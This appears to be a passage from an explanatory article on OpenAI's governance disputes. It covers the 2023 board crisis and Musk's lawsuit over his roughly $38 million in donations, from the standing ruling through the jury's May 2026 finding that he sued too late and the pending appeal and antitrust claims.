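Sutskever's complaint in 2023 resembled the one he and Brockman had made six years earlier in "Honest Thoughts", when they doubted Altman's motives as well as Musk's. Sutskever had now decided that Altman could not be trusted with AGI either. By 2025 he was more resigned. He said in the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at using power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

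The founders also made the crisis possible because they wanted a charity to control AGI, which meant that OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders. The directors could therefore dismiss a successful chief executive without warning over concerns about his candour, which shareholders at an ordinary company would hardly have allowed.

However, labs with other founders have had similar conflicts. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want one company to control AGI, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do better, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". This is one person's opinion, but he had spent three years working at the two companies.

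The commercial pressure on OpenAI is also well documented. In 2022, according to WIRED, Nadella complained to colleagues that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the following year because of the partnership. Early in 2023, he told Altman that "sooner is best" for selling ChatGPT subscriptions. A company with such a partner and competitors close behind has strong reasons to use its processors for products before long-term research.

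Leike's dispute would therefore probably have arisen at any lab that employed people like him and needed billions of dollars. Altman's dismissal is harder to imagine elsewhere, because it required both a co-founder who had worried for years about who would control AGI and a board that didn't answer to shareholders. Commercial pressure then did much to bring Altman back.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, has joined its board. He knows far more about the technical risks than most directors. But if the board ever wanted to remove a chief executive, it would face employees who own a quarter of the company and have already shown they can reverse such a decision.

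## Elon Musk's donations and the lawsuit over them

Musk asked a federal judge to remove Altman, whom OpenAI's directors had failed to remove in 2023, and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a business. He owned no shares in the company and had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, so his case depended on what he had donated and on what terms.

### From $100 million to $38 million

Musk has given several figures for his donations, on Twitter, on CNBC and in court, and they were lower in more formal settings. OpenAI has also published a figure.

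| Date | Where the figure appeared | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk's post on Twitter | About $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk's interview with CNBC | On the order of $50 million |
| February 2024 | Musk's first complaint, in a California state court | More than $44 million |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's public statement | Less than $45 million |
| January 2026 | Federal court order | About $38 million |
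| April 2026 | Musk's testimony | $38 million |

The lowest figure is the most reliable, because both sides had examined the payment records by then and neither disputed it. It is unclear what made up the other roughly $6 million in the 2024 complaint. Musk also gave Tesla cars to four OpenAI researchers, but the cars were worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

The $100 million in Musk's post does not match any record of payments, but the same sum appears in a message Altman sent him in October 2015. Reporters have described that message differently. Field writes that Altman suggested a starting commitment of $100 million from Musk and asked about a further $30 million over five years. Other reports treat the $100 million as the starting budget for the whole lab and the $30 million as Musk's share. The second reading makes more sense, since Altman and Brockman were still planning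 to raise $100 million in total that November. If this reading is right, Musk gave about $8 million more than Altman first asked of him, though far less than he later offered to guarantee.

The court order on FindLaw gives the main parts of the $38 million. Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020. Nearly all of the remaining $25.3 million or so must have come from his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, five of which would total $25 million.

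Musk stopped the quarterly payments in August 2017 but kept paying the rent. He paid just under $10 million of it, about a quarter of everything he gave, after he had quarrelled with the other founders and resigned from the board. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020.

In a January 2026 filing, Musk's lawyers described his $38 million as about 60 percent of OpenAI's early funding. If so, the early funding came to about $63 million:

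$38 million ÷ 0.60 ≈ $63 million

Musk's lawyers combined the $38 million he gave over nearly five years with a percentage that is right for the first two. By the end of 2017, he had given about $28 million of the $47 million that OpenAI had received, or 60 percent. His $38 million would be about 60 percent of $63 million, but total donations passed that amount during 2018, when he had given only around $30 million. Donors gave the nonprofit $133.2 million in all, and his share of that was 29 percent.

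### Whether a donor could sue

Musk first sued in state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims, including racketeering and false advertising, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them early on. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, finding that Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits" (Fortune, 2025), but she offered him an early trial.

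The two claims against OpenAI that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

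In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to decide these claims without a trial. It argued first that Musk had no standing, meaning no right to bring them. Under the traditional American rule, a donor can't sue over how a charity uses a gift. The state's attorney general is responsible for such suits, partly because charities would otherwise have to defend themselves against disappointed donors. Musk had applied for permission to sue on the state's behalf, and OpenAI noted that his application had failed.

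YC.org and Musk's donor-advised funds had legally owned the money before OpenAI received it, and Musk could claim a tax deduction immediately because he had given up control. OpenAI therefore also argued that he had never donated cash to it, and that any trust belonged to the intermediaries.

The main precedent for this was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor sued his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2022 that he had no standing.

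Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments on 15 January 2026. On the traditional rule, she relied on the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow. The second edition, from 1959, barred a settlor (the person who creates a trust) from suing to enforce a charitable trust. The third edition expressly allows it, and she found that California courts follow that edition. She also cited a 2005 California case in which a donor endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university accepted the money but did not appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

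As for the intermediaries, she pointed out that Pinkert had complained about his fund's fees, which he had never kept a right to advise on. Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money. He had kept and used a right to recommend where it went, and the funds had followed his recommendations. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

This is a sensible view of how such funds work, since their sponsors rarely refuse a donor's recommendation. But OpenAI had a point when it told the judge that no court had ever let such a donor sue the charity that ultimately received the money. It also argued that the UCLA donor had a written contract under which the money would go elsewhere if the university broke the terms, and Musk had no such contract. The judge's decision therefore expands donors' rights considerably, but it comes from a single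 trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

The parties also disputed whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Under the *Restatement*, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create the kind of trust he needed. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and the company said Musk had access to them and never objected. The two conditions he claimed also closely resembled OpenAI's public commitments, which apply to every donor's money.

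Even those commitments were looser than Musk implied. In the certificate that the founders filed in 2015, OpenAI pledged to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Gonzalez Rogers quoted this without the words "when applicable". In April 2020, while Musk was still paying the rent, OpenAI amended the certificate to replace "open source" with "distribute".

She thought the conditions could still be real. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even if the hospital already does such research, so a condition does not fail merely because it repeats the charity's mission. Whether Musk had set these conditions was a question for the trial.

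Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said the decision confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. That reading was generous, because at this stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who was resisting the motion, and she decided only that a jury could reasonably find for him. Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

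### Putting a price on recruiting and reputation

In January 2026, Musk's lawyers estimated that OpenAI had wrongfully gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion from his contributions, and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. They asked for the total, about $79 billion to $134 billion, which was roughly 2,100 to 3,500 times the $38 million he had given in cash.

The estimate came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist whom Musk hired as an expert witness. Wazzan based it on a comparison with start-ups, where an early investor can make many times the original stake. He attributed part of what OpenAI had become worth to Musk, counting both Musk's donations and his non-cash help, such as recruiting staff, introducing the founders to useful people and lending the project his reputation.

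The comparison's obvious weakness is that Musk received no shares. An investor's later gain follows from the price the investor and the company agreed on for each share. Musk had no such price, so any percentage had to rest on a judgment about how OpenAI would have fared without him. The nonprofit's entire stake in the company was worth about $130 billion that month. The lower estimate for OpenAI was half of that, and the higher one was more than four fifths.

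Such a judgment is hard to make about recruiting. Musk, Altman and Brockman all helped hire Sutskever, who then had to do the work himself. If each of the four could claim all the value that would have been lost without his own contribution, the total would be much more than the company is worth.

OpenAI and Microsoft were harsher. Their lawyers called Wazzan's method "made up", his results "unverifiable" and his approach "admittedly unprecedented", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. They also thought it implausible that a nonprofit should have to give billions of dollars to a donor who had become its competitor.

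OpenAI also objected that a trust needs property, and that time, expertise and reputation are not property anyone can hold in trust. Musk might have hoped to recover their value through a claim of unjust enrichment instead. But someone who claims payment for services generally has to show that both sides expected payment, and Musk plainly did not expect any. Gonzalez Rogers let his claim proceed without that proof because, she wrote, it "does not relate to the provision of Musk's services". On that reasoning, he probably could not have collected damages for recruiting.

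Musk changed his demands on 7 April, three weeks before the trial. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he promised not to seek any remedy for his own benefit and asked that the defendants, including Microsoft, return their gains to the OpenAI charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, take away their equity, reverse the conversion to a for-profit company, and supervise OpenAI's commitments to safety and open research from then on.

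This change answered the complaint about directly enriching a competitor, though xAI would still have gained a great deal if a court had dismantled its main rival's business. It also made Wazzan's hardest step, estimating Musk's share of the credit for OpenAI's success, less relevant. If the money was going back to the charity, the main question was how much the defendants had taken from it. Reporters continued to cite large totals, from $134 billion in The Decoder (2026) to $150 billion in The Star's *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026).

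### The trial and the verdict

In American courts, claims for ordinary damages usually carry a right to a jury, while a judge decides requests for fairness-based remedies such as enforcing a trust. After Musk dropped his fraud claims, those that remained were mostly requests for fairness-based remedies. On 16 April, Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that both sides had accepted the judge's proposal that the jury only advise her and that she hear evidence on remedies separately.

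The trial opened in Oakland in the last week of April and lasted three weeks. Most of the testimony was about the founders' motives and honesty. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions, but the jury never had to decide whether that was true.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May before finding unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations. According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

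Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. Since he filed in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Under the discovery rule, each period started when Musk learned of any wrongdoing by OpenAI or had good reason to look into it, which could be later than the wrongdoing itself.

Musk argued that he could not have known before 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. He said that OpenAI had changed in small steps and had told him little about the important ones. His argument has some merit, since Altman does not seem to have told him about the size of the profit caps or the transfer of assets to the company.

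Musk had received the term sheet for the company and a draft of its announcement by March 2019. The Star, which dated the term sheet to 2017, reported his testimony that he had read only its headline. This was a poor defence, because what he would have found by reading the rest also counts legally. He had also said in a deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled".

Musk's public comment in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI is probably the strongest evidence that he sued too late. A donor who believed that had good reason to ask what had happened to the charity. A three-year limit counted from that comment would have expired in September 2023, five months before he first sued. The jurors used a somewhat later date. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) cites a New York Times report that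 they found he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers had considered much of the same evidence and decided that it did not settle the matter. Her decision is consistent with the jury's verdict in May, because she only had to decide whether reasonable people could disagree, while the jury had to decide the matter itself. After the verdict, she said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

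Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was "WHEN they did it". The jury made no such finding. It also did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises or that Musk's gifts were unconditional, so OpenAI can't fairly treat the verdict as approval of its conversion.

### The appeal and the claims that remain

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). On 26 May, Swift (2026) wrote in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal. Coverage up to July 2026 does not report a filing.

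The delay may be procedural, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial court enters final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge agrees to separate out the finished part. Gonzalez Rogers had split the lawsuit into two phases in April 2025, and the trial dealt only with the first. Musk and xAI still have antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims. OpenAI has counterclaims over what it considers a sham offer by Musk in February 2025 to buy its assets for $97.4 billion.

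On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the talks would cover the antitrust claims and everything else that had no final judgment, which could include the claims Musk had just lost. Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that might lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims, although the judge was sceptical of them.

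The verdict would be difficult to overturn on appeal. When Musk should have discovered the alleged wrong is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact if there is reasonable evidence for them. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge explained the discovery rule wrongly. OpenAI could also ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the result by arguing that Musk never had standing, so an appeal would put at risk the one significant point he won.

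### Gifts without written conditions

For now, a donor with nothing in writing may still get a hearing in a federal court in California, which is more than many charities would have expected. Gonzalez Rogers was willing to let a jury decide, based on emails, founding documents and Musk's own testimony, whether he had attached conditions to his donations. Giving through intermediaries did not keep his claim from trial. However, after two lawsuits and a three-week trial, Musk still has no answer on whether the conditions existed.

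Musk's September 2017 email telling the others to leave or continue as a nonprofit is the closest thing to a written condition on his donations. He had already made all his large payments by then, so only the later rent, about $10 or $11 million, could have depended on the assurances he received in reply. The same message sent with his first payment in 2016 would have been much stronger evidence of a condition on the whole $38 million.

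The UCLA donor had done better by agreeing in advance what the money was for and where it would go if the university did not comply. Musk's use of donor-advised funds made such terms difficult. According to OpenAI's motion, these funds tell donors in writing that they cannot attach material restrictions to a grant. A donor who wants enforceable conditions should probably give directly to the charity and sign an agreement with it, even if that is less convenient for tax purposes.

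Open Philanthropy relied instead on its board seat, which came with its $30 million grant and gave it a vote before the important decisions were made. Musk gave up his seat six months before Altman sent him the plan for the company. After leaving the board, he could still stop paying OpenAI's rent or complain in public, and he eventually did both, but neither gave him any say in its decisions.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power than any donor. They can enforce a charity's stated purpose on the public's behalf, so they did not need to prove that a donor had attached a condition to a gift. Before OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, they negotiated terms with it that included continued control by the nonprofit. Musk thought those terms were far too weak, but he could not make either official ask for more.
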